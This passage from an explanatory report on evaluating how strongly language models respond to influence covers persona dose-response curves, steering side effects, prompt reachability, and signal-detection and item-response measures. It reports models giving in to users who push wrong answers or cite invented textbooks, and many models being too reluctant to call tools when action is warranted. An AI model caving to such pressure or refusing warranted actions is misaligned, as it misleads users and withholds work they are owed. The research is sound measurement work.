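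Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a formula to such curves. They took persona statements from the same Anthropic collection, but instead of listing principles they showed the model up to 128 example exchanges in which the assistant had already answered in character. If $N$ is the number of examples and $p$ the probability of answering in character, then

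$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $b$ is the baseline on the log-odds scale, $\gamma$ is the strength of the response (not the steerability index, which has the same symbol) and $\alpha$ makes each further example count for less. With invented values of $b=-4$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the curve is S-shaped:

| Examples | 0 | 4 | 16 | 36 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of answering in character | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

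The first four examples add 10 points and the next twelve add 38, so an evaluator who stopped at four might call this model resistant just before its behaviour changed sharply. A model with the same $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ but a higher baseline, with $b$ at −2, reaches 50% after only 4 examples instead of 16, although each example has the same effect on its log-odds. A model that needs fewer examples to reach a threshold therefore doesn't necessarily respond more strongly to them.

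The formula's predictions for conditions left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the models' actual probabilities. This supports the log-odds scale, but only for averages over many questions in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. We don't yet know whether a user's repeated objections produce the same curve in a much larger model.

Dose can also mean the strength of the wording. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) has models answer as a person who strongly rejects, slightly rejects, slightly values or strongly values something, on a scale from −2 to +2. Some values, such as conformity, hardly moved in either direction. But the grades are only labels, so the step from "slightly" to "strongly" may be a larger dose for one value than for another.

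### Errors of size and side effects

Miehling and colleagues test only the trait they are steering. If a prompt made a model more conscientious but also less agreeable, the index for conscientiousness wouldn't show the drop in agreeableness. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measures several attributes at once. The researchers asked models to rewrite texts and used fixed rules to score reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and length, each from 0 to 1. Each text is then a point in a four-dimensional space, and each request is an arrow from the source text $z_0$ to a goal $z^*$.

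The steering error is the distance between the goal and the model's output $\hat z$. Chang and colleagues split it into two parts. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the length of the requested move. Orthogonality, which measures side effects, is the error at right angles to that direction, divided by the length of the actual move.

Suppose a user wants a text to be harder to read but no more formal. Its reading difficulty is 0.3 and should become 0.7, while its formality should stay at 0.4. The model returns a text with a difficulty of 0.5 and a formality of 0.6. It has moved 0.2 in the requested direction and 0.2 sideways, so:

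- The steering error is $\sqrt{0.2^2+0.2^2} = 0.28$.
- Miscalibration is $0.2/0.4 = 0.5$, because the model made only half the requested change.
- Orthogonality is $0.2/0.28 = 0.71$.

The invented rewrite is typical of the real ones. On single attempts, Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median orthogonality of any model, 0.718, which means about as much sideways movement as movement along the requested line. Its median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking levels at random. Larger models were better at judging the size of a change, with a median miscalibration of 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for the 70B version, but side effects hardly improved with size. Llama 3.3 70B did better when the request followed a common association, such as harder to read and more formal (a steering error of 0.404), than when it went against one, such as harder to read and less formal (0.535).

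Neither better prompts nor an instruction to change nothing else solved the problem. When the small Llama 3.1 8B generated four rewrites and only the best was kept, its steering error fell to 0.404, lower than any model achieved in one attempt. So the model can produce better rewrites, but it rarely does so in a single attempt.

Miscalibration has no sign, so a model that makes half the requested change gets the same score as one that makes one and a half times the change. A model that ignores the request scores well on side effects because it changes nothing. In a simpler test with two attributes, Llama 3.1 8B returned the text unchanged in 13% of cases, which helped keep its average orthogonality down to 0.147. Training it to reduce steering error ended the copying and cut the average error from 0.300 to 0.119, but orthogonality rose slightly to 0.160, so the model would seem to have got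 worse if judged only on side effects.

### What some prompt can achieve

All these tests measure a model's response to prompts the evaluator has chosen. One can also ask whether there is any prompt that would produce a given output. This question comes from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering systems such as aircraft. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) emphasises that engineers can often steer a system without fully understanding it, by measuring a few quantities and correcting them as they go.

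Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, applied control theory to prompting. The reachable set $R^k(x_0)$ contains every output the model can be made to produce by adding a prompt of at most $k$ tokens (text fragments) to a starting text $x_0$. The researchers explored this set by taking short passages from Wikipedia, choosing a target next token for each, and using search algorithms to look for a prompt that made the target the model's most likely choice.

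Prompts of up to 10 tokens could make three early models produce a passage's true next token over 97% of the time. When the target was one of the 75 tokens that were already most likely, the prompts succeeded at least 85% of the time. For targets drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary, the success rate was 46% for Falcon 7B. In some cases, four tokens or fewer turned one of the least likely tokens into the most likely. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the models are old and each output was a single token.

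Reachability is also a poor guide to how a model behaves in ordinary use. If one prompt in a million makes Model C give a certain answer and half of all prompts make Model D give it, the answer is in both models' reachable sets. The prompts a search algorithm finds needn't resemble anything a person would type. Most chat models will also repeat a harmless sentence on request, so nearly every such sentence is reachable, and its reachability doesn't help distinguish the models. A failed search is inconclusive too, because a better algorithm might have succeeded. Reachability matters most for security, where an attacker needs only one prompt that works.

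Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, bring the idea closer to ordinary use by sampling normal requests instead of searching for unusual ones. They count an outcome as reachable only if it occurs with at least a chosen probability $p$. If there are $N$ possible outcomes, the number of samples needed to see all the reachable ones with confidence $1-\delta$ is

$$m \ge \max\left(N, \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right).$$

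For example, an evaluator might divide formality into 10 bands. With 104 samples, they can be 95% sure of having seen every band that occurs at least 5% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues then looked for outcomes reachable from at least 90% of starting conversations. They asked three small models for stories with a given level of formality and told them after each attempt whether the result was too formal or too informal. Without examples, none of the models covered the full range within five turns. With five examples in the first request, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B did, but SmolLM3 3B didn't. A model can cover the full range and still miss the level the user asked for, and the models often overshot even when the feedback gave the exact score. In a single turn without examples, a larger Qwen model with 14 billion parameters missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33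 for random stories. The statistical guarantee applies only to the chosen mix of requests, starting conversations and scoring method, so an evaluator who changes any of these has to sample again.

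## Separating the effect of influence from what the model can do

When a model replies in English despite a system prompt instruction to use French, the instruction may have too little influence on it, or the model may be unable to write French. A firmer instruction might change the reply in the first case, but not in the second.

A model can also look easy to influence because it can't do the task. If it can't solve a puzzle, it has no sound answer of its own, so it may accept whatever the user proposes.

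### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is to use tasks so easy that ability isn't in doubt, such as replying in capital letters. This assumes that a model is about as easily influenced on easy tasks as on hard ones, which can be badly wrong. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), a user pushed a wrong answer for three turns in conversations with eight models, all with extended reasoning switched off. The models ended up adopting the user's answer in 1.3% of conversations about well-established facts and 29.7% of those about difficult logic puzzles.

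Another remedy is to test ability separately. Yang and colleagues ran every puzzle under 13 kinds of pressure, each time recording the model's answer before the pressure began. For each conversation, they used the model's initial answers in the other 12 to judge whether it could solve the puzzle. They counted it as able if at least 80% of those answers were right and unable if at most 20% were, and left out the cases in between. On the difficult puzzles, models adopted the user's wrong answer in 3.5% of conversations when they could solve the puzzle and in 35.5% when they couldn't. Most of the apparent caving in therefore came from models that lacked a good answer and followed a confident user.

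The puzzles a model can solve may also be the ones where the user's error is easier to spot. To examine this, Yang and colleagues asked two questions about the same puzzle, one where a single clue refuted the user's answer and one where the model had to combine at least four clues to refute it. All eight models adopted the wrong answer more often on the second question, by 7 to 43 percentage points.

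A model's score on an ability test depends on the settings, so the test may not show everything the model can do. With reasoning at maximum, Claude Sonnet 5 solved all the difficult puzzles it completed, up from 70%, and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 98%, up from 24%. Neither model adopted any wrong answers at that setting. Claude's rate had been 19.2%, but with maximum reasoning Claude ran out of space on some of the largest puzzles. In conversations it completed under both settings, the drop was only 7.8 points. The extra reasoning may also have made Claude harder to sway in general. It endorsed users' personal choices, which have no correct answer, in 25% of conversations, down from 44%. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate hardly changed.

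The remaining remedy is to set goals that the model is known to be able to reach, for example by choosing something it has already produced. This assumes that such goals resemble the ones people actually have. (Item response models, which estimate ability and task difficulty together, offer a further route, and the same ambiguity returns when fine-tuning fails to change a model.)

### The producibility gap and the steerability gap

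Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, built a test on attainable goals. They use "steerability" for how well a user with a particular goal can guide a model to it. Let $X$ be the set of all possible outputs, $S_m$ the set that model $m$ can produce, and $r(x)$ the value of output $x$ to a certain user. The best possible value is $r_X^*$, the best the model can produce is $r_{S_m}^*$, and $h(m,r)$ is the output the user actually ends up with. The value lost is $r_X^* - r(h(m,r))$. Subtracting $r_{S_m}^*$ and adding it back splits the loss in two:

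$$r_X^* - r(h(m,r)) = \underbrace{r_X^* - r_{S_m}^*}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{r_{S_m}^* - r(h(m,r))}_{\text{steerability gap}}.$$

Neither gap can be negative, because the best possible output is at least as good as the best output the model can produce, which is at least as good as the output the user gets.

Suppose a designer rates illustrations for a poster from 0 to 10. The best possible illustration would score 10, the best this model can produce would score 8, and the designer's prompts produce one that scores 5. The producibility gap is 2 points, which only a better model could recover. The steerability gap is 3 points, which is the most that better prompting could add. If another model's best illustration would score 6 and the designer still got a 5, the gaps would be 4 and 1, so better prompting could add at most one point.

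In practice nobody knows the figure of 8, since finding it would mean searching through everything the model can produce. Vafa and colleagues avoid the search by generating an image with the model, showing it to a user and asking the user to recreate it with the same model. The value of an attempt is minus its distance from the goal image $x_g$, $r(x) = -d(x_g, x)$. The goal itself scores 0, the best possible value, and the model has already produced it. So $r_X^*$ and $r_{S_m}^*$ are both 0, the producibility gap is 0, and all of the loss, $d(x_g, h(m,r))$, is the steerability gap.

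The researchers ran this test on 10 image models with 554 goal images and 277 participants, who had five attempts at each goal. Other people compared the results with the goals and rated 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first only 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Some of the users' improvement was luck, because anyone who tries several prompts will probably find one that works better than the first. To estimate how much, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite users' first prompts without seeing the goal or any of the images. With as many attempts as the users had, GPT-4o achieved 52% of their improvement from first to best attempt, and with 20 rewrites it achieved 87%. A smaller study of five language models asked users to recreate reworded news headlines without using words from the goal. It found no reliable improvement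 between the first and last attempts.

The steerability gap also reflects the user's skill, because $h(m,r)$ depends on the person as well as the model. A poor description will miss the goal even if the model follows it exactly. The interface also affects the gap. In a study with 500 participants, Vafa and colleagues let users of an older image model choose between suggested variations instead of rewriting their prompts. With suggestions optimised using simulated users, the last image beat the first 74% of the time, compared with 55% for text prompts, although the image model was the same. To compare models, an evaluator therefore needs similar users, the same interface and the same number of attempts.

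Attainable goals have two other weaknesses. They are drawn from each model's own images, so users of a model that produces intricate images have harder targets. A model can also score well because it produces a narrow range of images, and one that could produce only one image would have no steerability gap. When the researchers restricted an image model to a single random seed, the number that fixes its random choices, users came closer to their goals, but the model could match fewer images from other models.

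The gap measures how useful a model's responses are to someone with a goal. A model that ignores half of each prompt leaves users far from their goals, but so does one that redraws the whole picture when they change one word. A large gap therefore doesn't imply low susceptibility, and an evaluator still needs a baseline comparison to measure how strongly a model responds.

### Sensitivity and criterion

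Many influences push a model towards one response, such as granting a refund, rather than towards a detailed goal. An evaluator wants to know whether the pressure makes the model worse at telling which refunds are due or just more likely to grant refunds in general. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgement, separates these two effects.

The evaluator needs some cases where the response is warranted and some where it isn't. The hit rate $H$ is how often the model responds in the first kind, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is how often it responds in the second. The theory treats each case as giving the model some amount of evidence for responding, which varies from case to case along a bell curve. The curve for warranted cases lies further up the scale, and the model responds whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between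 the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right].$$

Here $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.50) = 0$, $z(0.69) \approx 0.5$ and $z(0.84) \approx 1$. A negative $c$ means the model tends to respond, and a positive $c$ means it tends not to.

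Consider an invented refund assistant that serves equal numbers of customers who are and aren't owed a refund.

| Customer | Grants refunds that are due ($H$) | Grants forbidden refunds ($F$) | $d'$ | $c$ | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0 | 69% |
| Angry | 0.84 | 0.50 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 67% |
| Cites an invented law | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | −0.5 | 50% |

Anger lowers the criterion without changing sensitivity, so the assistant distinguishes the two groups as well as before but requires less evidence before paying. The invented law lowers the criterion by the same amount and also reduces sensitivity to zero, so the assistant pays both groups equally often. A stricter threshold would undo the effect of the anger but could not restore the sensitivity lost to the law. An evaluator who counted only forbidden refunds would see a rise of 19 points with anger and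 38 with the law, and might conclude that the law has the same effect as anger, only stronger.

Real influences can do both kinds of damage. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) had users push seven models away from both right and wrong answers. Giving in counts as a hit when the user is right and a false alarm when the user is wrong. Five models gave in more readily when the user named a textbook the model couldn't consult than when the user simply disagreed, and in four models $d'$ fell as well. It fell even though the textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, which might have helped a model tell the two apart.

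A defence can also look better than it is if we measure only how often the model gives in to wrong users. Basta and colleagues told three of the models to change an answer only if the change survived a re-check. When the user claimed authority, Llama 3.3 70B's rate of giving in to wrong users fell from 97% to 11%, but its rate of accepting valid corrections also fell, from 99% to 38%. In GPT-6 Luna, the instruction raised the criterion under every type of pressure and didn't improve $d'$ under any.

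### When the two numbers mislead

Like odds ratios, $d'$ and $c$ become unreliable near 0% and 100%. Without the instruction, Llama gave in to pressure in 96–100% of conversations, whether the user was right or wrong. Rates of 99% and 96% give a $d'$ of about 0.6, while 99% and 99% give 0. Basta and colleagues therefore treat Llama's $d'$ and $c$ as uninterpretable, and say that part of its apparent gain in $d'$ from the instruction came from its rates moving away from 100%.

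The formulas also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. If they aren't, moving the threshold alone changes $d'$. One remedy is to have the model score every case and use those scores to calculate the AUC, which is the chance that a warranted case scores higher than an unwarranted one. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. For factual questions, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) similarly compares the probabilities a model assigns to the correct answer and to its own wrong answer. Because the model doesn't generate anything at this stage, the sampling temperature doesn't affect the result.

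A low $d'$ doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant information. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) asked six open models, before and after post-training, whether people or AI systems had written various German texts. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity separated the two kinds of text well, so the models contained the information. But they used it badly in their answers, which didn't separate the texts well and often ranked human texts as more AI-like than AI texts, giving a negative $d'$. A shifted threshold can't explain a negative $d'$, since it moves hits and false alarms in the same direction.

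Some shifts in the criterion are also appropriate. If an evaluator tells a model that most of the texts are AI-written, the model should need less evidence to call any one of them AI-written. Laubrock compared how far the models shifted their criterion after such statements with how far an ideal judge would. The models shifted too little before post-training, and most shifted too much afterwards.

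### A study of when models act

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, applied this approach to 44 open models. They begin with two models that scored almost the same on When2Call, which tests whether a model can tell when to use a tool. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on cases that need the tool and cases that don't, was 0.65 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.64 for Phi-3.5 mini. But Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it most of the time, including many times when it shouldn't have.

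An ordinary test can show this contrast, but the criterion it yields depends on its mix of cases, so the zero point differs from one test to another. Dong and colleagues therefore built FLIPACT, a set of 1,880 questions in which a rule calculates the evidence for acting. Each question describes a physical problem and asks whether using a certain tool is wise. The state $v$ says how far things are from normal, and the tool moves the state by $\delta\mu$, where $\delta$ is the direction and $\mu$ the size of the effect. The evidence is how much closer to normal the tool brings things:

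$$\Delta U = |v| - |v + \delta\mu|.$$

The right answer is "yes" if $\Delta U$ is positive. A very dry room has $v = -2$ and a humidifier adds 2, so $\Delta U = 2 - 0 = 2$. In a dangerously wet room, where $v = 3$, the same humidifier gives $\Delta U = 3 - 5 = -2$. Many questions come in such pairs, so the model has to use both the humidifier's effect and the state of the room.

To each model's answers the researchers fitted the curve

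$$P(\text{Yes}) = \sigma\big(a(\Delta U - \tau)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1. The slope $a$ measures sensitivity. The criterion $\tau$ is the amount of evidence at which the model says "yes" half the time, so a positive value means it demands more evidence than the rule.

Sensitivity behaved like an ability. It generally rose with model size within a family, for example from 0.34 to 0.58 between the 4- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, and it correlated at about 0.7 with $d'$ on three of four other tests of when to act. The criterion followed size much less closely. Two releases of Mistral Small with the same number of parameters had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10. With reasoning switched off, the researchers could estimate the criterion well for 21 models, and 18 of these were too reluctant to act.

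Dong and colleagues then tried to move the criterion on its own, first with activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity as it runs. On When2Call, this shifted the criterion towards acting in all five models in the main test. Mistral Small shifted most, from calling the tool in 37% of cases to 55%. No model's accuracy changed by more than four points. However, the researchers chose among steering strengths that kept $d'$ within 25% of its original value, so the stability of $d'$ partly reflects that choice. In a wider set of 16 models, 11 moved significantly towards acting, but only four passed all the checks against steering in other directions.

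The second method was distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. The researchers trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves on half the questions, then tested them without steering on the other half.

| Model | Sensitivity $a$ | Criterion $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.47 → 0.55 | +2.33 → −2.11 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.75 → 0.73 | +1.88 → +0.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.36 → 0.35 | +2.17 → +0.30 |
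| Mistral Small 24B | 0.59 → 0.42 | +3.47 → +0.19 |

None of the changes in sensitivity is significant, but that doesn't show they are all zero. A further test ruled out changes larger than 0.12 for Qwen3.5 and Gemma but was inconclusive for the other two models. Better evidence comes from six other benchmarks, which the researchers did not use to choose the steering strength. The criterion moved towards acting in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that they could score. The AUC stayed within 0.02 of its original value on the five benchmarks where they could calculate it. They needed the AUC because $d'$ can appear to change a lot when the AUC barely does. On QuestBench, which tests whether a model can tell if a problem contains enough information to solve, Qwen3's $d'$ appeared to rise by 0.72 while its AUC fell by 0.01.

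Accuracy rose on benchmarks where a model had been too reluctant to act and mostly fell where it had been too ready. Training on the correct answers, by contrast, raised sensitivity $a$ by about 0.5 to 1.2 and accuracy by 17 to 24 points on new FLIPACT questions. It also moved the criterion close to zero, but the gain in sensitivity didn't carry over reliably to the other benchmarks.

### What else the criterion contains

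A model that simply prefers the word "no" will look cautious on FLIPACT. To detect this, Dong and colleagues reversed the question, as Huang and Zhang did. For example, they asked "Is using the tool a mistake?", so that "no" meant acting. If $\tau_d$ is the real threshold and $b$ the preference for "no", the measured criterion is $\tau_d + b$ with the normal wording and $\tau_d - b$ with the reversed one. For GLM-4 32B, the two values were +2.56 and about −4.28. Their average gives $\tau_d = -0.86$ and half their difference gives $b = 3.42$. The model was slightly too willing to act, and looked reluctant only because it strongly preferred "no". The same preference explained the reluctance of three Qwen3.5 models, but the other 12 of the 16 models tested were still reluctant after the correction.

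Much of the effect of distillation was also that the models came to prefer a word. Under the reversed wordings, most of the shift on FLIPACT changed direction, as it would if the models had mainly learned to say "yes". The researchers checked this by testing two of the models on two benchmarks without yes-or-no answers. Training to imitate the steered copy moved the criterion further than training that only favoured "yes", so something broader than a preference for "yes" did carry over. But the shifts on these benchmarks were only 0.04 to 0.21, compared with up to 1.97 on the yes-or-no ones.

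Results from restricted answer formats can fail to carry over to free text in other ways. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), steering that had worked on multiple-choice questions also moved sycophancy in the expected direction in open-ended replies, but steering hallucination in either direction raised its score from 1.86 to about 2.08.

The FLIPACT criterion also did not consistently predict how ready models were to act on other benchmarks. Across 18 models, its correlation with $c$ was about zero on When2Call and QuestBench and 0.19 on When2Tool, another test of tool use. It reached 0.51 on a fourth benchmark, but only because of three models. The samples are small, so a modest correlation could have been missed. Still, an evaluator can't assume that a model that is cautious on one task will be cautious on another, and should measure the criterion on the task in question.

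Even on one task, a model's criterion can depend on the options it is given. Dong and colleagues also tested JEV, a model that returns probabilities instead of text. On When2Call, when JEV could only judge whether calling the tool was right, it was far too ready to act, with a criterion of −1.15. Its criterion was +0.02 when it could also choose to ask the user for more information or to decline.

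## Placing tendencies and pressure on a common scale

A refund assistant can fail by paying everyone or by paying no one, and some cases leave more room for error than others. To predict how pressure will affect its decisions, an evaluator needs to know how far the pressure shifts the assistant and how large a shift each case allows before the decision becomes wrong. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, can put both on one scale.

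### Item response theory

The theory gives each test taker an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $b$, measured in the same units. In the widely used two-parameter model, the probability of a right answer is

$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped logistic function that Dong and colleagues fitted to FLIPACT answers. A test taker whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. The discrimination $a$ controls how steep the curve is at that midpoint, as *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) explains. With $a=1$, a test taker one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time and one a unit below succeeds 27% of the time. With $a=3$, the figures are 95% and 5%.

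Statisticians usually estimate abilities and difficulties together, from a table of right and wrong answers. The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. For example, adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

Voudouris and colleagues raise a more serious objection. If the estimates come only from performance, a high difficulty means only that many systems failed the question, and what makes it hard remains unknown. The estimates also shift when stronger systems join the comparison, although a model's ability can't depend on which other models were tested. Their remedy is to keep the curve but rate each question's demands before seeing which systems fail it.

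In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) put models' abilities and the demands of questions on the same scales. They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing levels of demand from 0 to 5 or more for something like logical reasoning, and had a language model use them to rate 16,108 questions. A model's ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, so it doesn't depend on how other models perform.

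### Why a tendency needs two limits

More caution can make a model worse at a task, whereas more ability shouldn't. Suppose a model must choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5, so the second is best. A slightly overcautious model takes the certain $10, and an extremely reckless one takes the 1% chance. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues put the limits for this question at −3 and +1 on a scale of risk aversion, where negative numbers mean seeking risk, so a model can be quite reckless and still choose correctly, but only a little overcautious.

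Psychologists have long drawn a similar distinction. *Ideal Point Modeling of Non-cognitive Constructs* (Tay and Ng, 2018) compares an ability question to a hurdle, which a stronger candidate is always more likely to clear. Agreement with an attitude statement depends more on how closely the statement matches the person's own view. Political moderates agree most with moderate statements and less with extreme ones on either side, so the curve is hill-shaped. The choice of curve can affect the findings. In one comparison that Tay and Ng describe, scoring with a hill-shaped model always found a curved relationship between conscientiousness and job performance, whereas conventional scoring found it in only 37.5% or 75% of cases. But simulations show that the hill-shaped model can also produce a spurious curved relationship when the answers follow the hurdle pattern.

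Romero-Alvarado and colleagues apply the hill to success at a task instead of agreement with a statement. They give each question two limits because a single ideal level wouldn't show how much deviation is acceptable. If a red pot holds $100 and a blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red loses money, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. A single number also couldn't distinguish a question that requires perfect neutrality from one where the preference makes no difference, since the midpoint is zero in both cases.

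### Building the two-sided curve

Let $\theta$ now be the strength of a tendency, and let $b_l$ and $b_u$ be a question's lower and upper limits. The natural starting point is to multiply two logistic curves:

$$\sigma\big(a(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u-\theta)\big).$$

The first factor is small when the model has too little of the tendency, and the second is small when it has too much. But their product never reaches 1. With $a=1$, it peaks at 0.91 when the limits are −2 and 4, and at only 0.39 when they are 0 and 1. The narrower limits make the question more demanding, though a model with exactly the right tendency should still succeed on it.

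Dividing by the peak fixes the height but creates another problem. For the question with limits of 0 and 1, the probability at each limit rises to 0.94, so the limits no longer mark the points where success drops to about half. The researchers therefore make the curve steeper for narrow intervals before dividing. If $r$ is half the width of the interval, the adjusted slope and the final curve are

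$$a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1, \qquad P(\theta) = \frac{\sigma\big(a'(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a'(b_u-\theta)\big)}{\sigma(a'r)^2}.$$

For limits of −2 and 4, $r$ is 3 and the slope rises from 1 to 1.40, which gives:

| Strength of the tendency | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.20 |

With $a=1$, the probability at the limits stays between 0.50 and 0.57 for intervals of any width. If one limit goes to infinity, the formula becomes the ordinary two-parameter curve, so the capability model is a special case.

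The adjustment to the slope is a practical choice that makes the curve behave well, and no theory of model behavior requires it. Setting the peak to 1 makes a stronger assumption, that a model with the right tendency always succeeds. This is plausible only for questions so easy that nothing else could cause a failure.

### Estimating a model's level

To find a model's level, the researchers look for the $\theta$ that makes its actual answers most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. If $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer to question $i$ and 0 for a wrong one, they maximise

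$$\ell(\theta)=\sum_i \Big[y_i\log P_i(\theta) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-P_i(\theta)\big)\Big].$$

Suppose a model correctly answers the question with limits of −2 and 4 but gets the gamble, with limits of −3 and 1, wrong, and both items have a slope of 1. If the model's level is 1, the probability of this pair of answers is 1.00 × 0.46 = 0.46. At 2.5 it is 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.84, and at 4 it is 0.52 × 0.99 = 0.51. The best estimate of the model's level is about 2.5. The wrong answer alone would fit a very reckless model as well as a cautious one, but a very reckless model would probably have failed the other question too.

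The common scale also shows why a change in accuracy is a poor measure of susceptibility to this kind of pressure. Suppose a prompt makes a model more cautious, moving it from −1 to 2. Its chance of success falls from 1.00 to 0.17 on the gamble but rises from 0.83 to 0.97 on the other question. An evaluator who averaged over a mix of such questions might see little change in accuracy, even though the model had moved three levels.

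### Applying graded pressure

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested 12 models on four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about). For each tendency, they used a set of easy multiple-choice questions. The paper's main text gives about 250 questions per set, but the appendix gives 348 to 359.

The models answered every set with no system prompt and then with each of seven graded ones. For risk, the prompts ranged from an "absolute and unconditional" preference for certainty at +3 to an equally absolute preference for the biggest possible gain at −3, with a "mild" preference for certainty at +1 and no preference at 0. The researchers estimated $\theta$ separately under each prompt and compared it with the level the prompt specified.

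The correlation between requested and measured levels was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency. Part of this agreement comes from the design. The +2 prompt for risk instructs the model to choose the safer option unless the risky one has, for example, more than twice its expected value. The rubric for rating the questions also compares the preference with expected value, so a model that applies the stated rule should land well above zero. The high correlations are good evidence that models can follow graded instructions, but weaker evidence about how they respond to informal pressure, such as an angry customer who never mentions a rule.

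Eight of the 11 lower correlations were for seeking company, including 0.12 for NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 14B and 0.30 for Qwen3 4B Thinking. The researchers describe Nemotron and GPT-4o (0.60) as resisting the prompts, but a model that resisted would have stayed near its baseline. At −3, the most solitary setting, Nemotron measured +2.74, which is strongly sociable. Without that reading, its correlation would be about 0.9. Qwen3 4B Thinking also reversed at −3, measuring +3.16. For GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 3, the estimate at −3 was 1.44 with a standard error of 1.96, so the answers hardly constrained it. Someone should read these four models' answers before calling any of them resistant. The prompt can work, since seven of the other eight models moved in the requested direction at −3.

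A low correlation can also come from the prompt. In *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025), the correlation between requested and measured openness in Llama 3 8B was 0.49 with a simple description of the trait and 0.82 with a more specific one.

### Regularity and distance

A correlation measures how closely the readings follow a straight line, whatever the steepness of that line. Two versions of Qwen3 4B both had a correlation of 0.97 on the colour questions:

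| Requested level | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | −1.25 | −0.81 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 1.21 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | −2.84 | −2.77 | −0.46 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 2.79 | 2.85 |

The Thinking version moved more than twice as far as the Instruct version. A straight line fitted to its readings rises by 1.04 for each requested level, against 0.38 for the Instruct version, and its range is 5.69, against 2.46. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use "steerability" for the correlation, so the two versions are equally steerable by their measure, but the Thinking version is much more susceptible in this report's terms.

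*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) prompted a model at nine levels of each trait and used a rank correlation instead. This suits levels that have an order but no fixed spacing, but it also doesn't measure distance. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) measures distance directly by dividing the change from baseline by the full range of the answer scale, much as Miehling and colleagues' index does.

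The slope and range don't show how a model's response changes from one level of pressure to the next. The Thinking version's reading barely changes with a mild request for red, jumps by 2.45 between +1 and +2, and then stops rising. It may have stopped because the questions can't measure a stronger tendency. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 also measured exactly 2.85 at +3, as all three models would if they chose red every time. Evaluators should therefore publish the reading at each level as well as the slope and range.

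The readings also show where a model started. Llama 3.2 3B had a correlation of 0.95 on giving unfounded opinions, but its readings ran only from −1.64 to −0.18. Even the strongest prompt left it on the reserved side of neutral, and the researchers can't tell whether it was unable to follow the prompts or resisted them. On risk, the same model measured −2.79 with no system prompt and +1.33 when told to have no preference. The strongest prompt for caution brought it to +3.30, which is 6.1 levels above the first baseline but only 2.0 above the second.

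The requested levels, like the grades in *VALUEFLOW*, are only labels for a dose. *Persona Dosing* (2026) alters a model's internal activity instead of its prompt, and the same setting can produce different strengths in different traits and models. It therefore measures a dose-response curve first, then uses the curve to find the setting that should produce a requested strength. Evaluators could calibrate graded prompts in the same way.

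### Do tendencies help predict failures?

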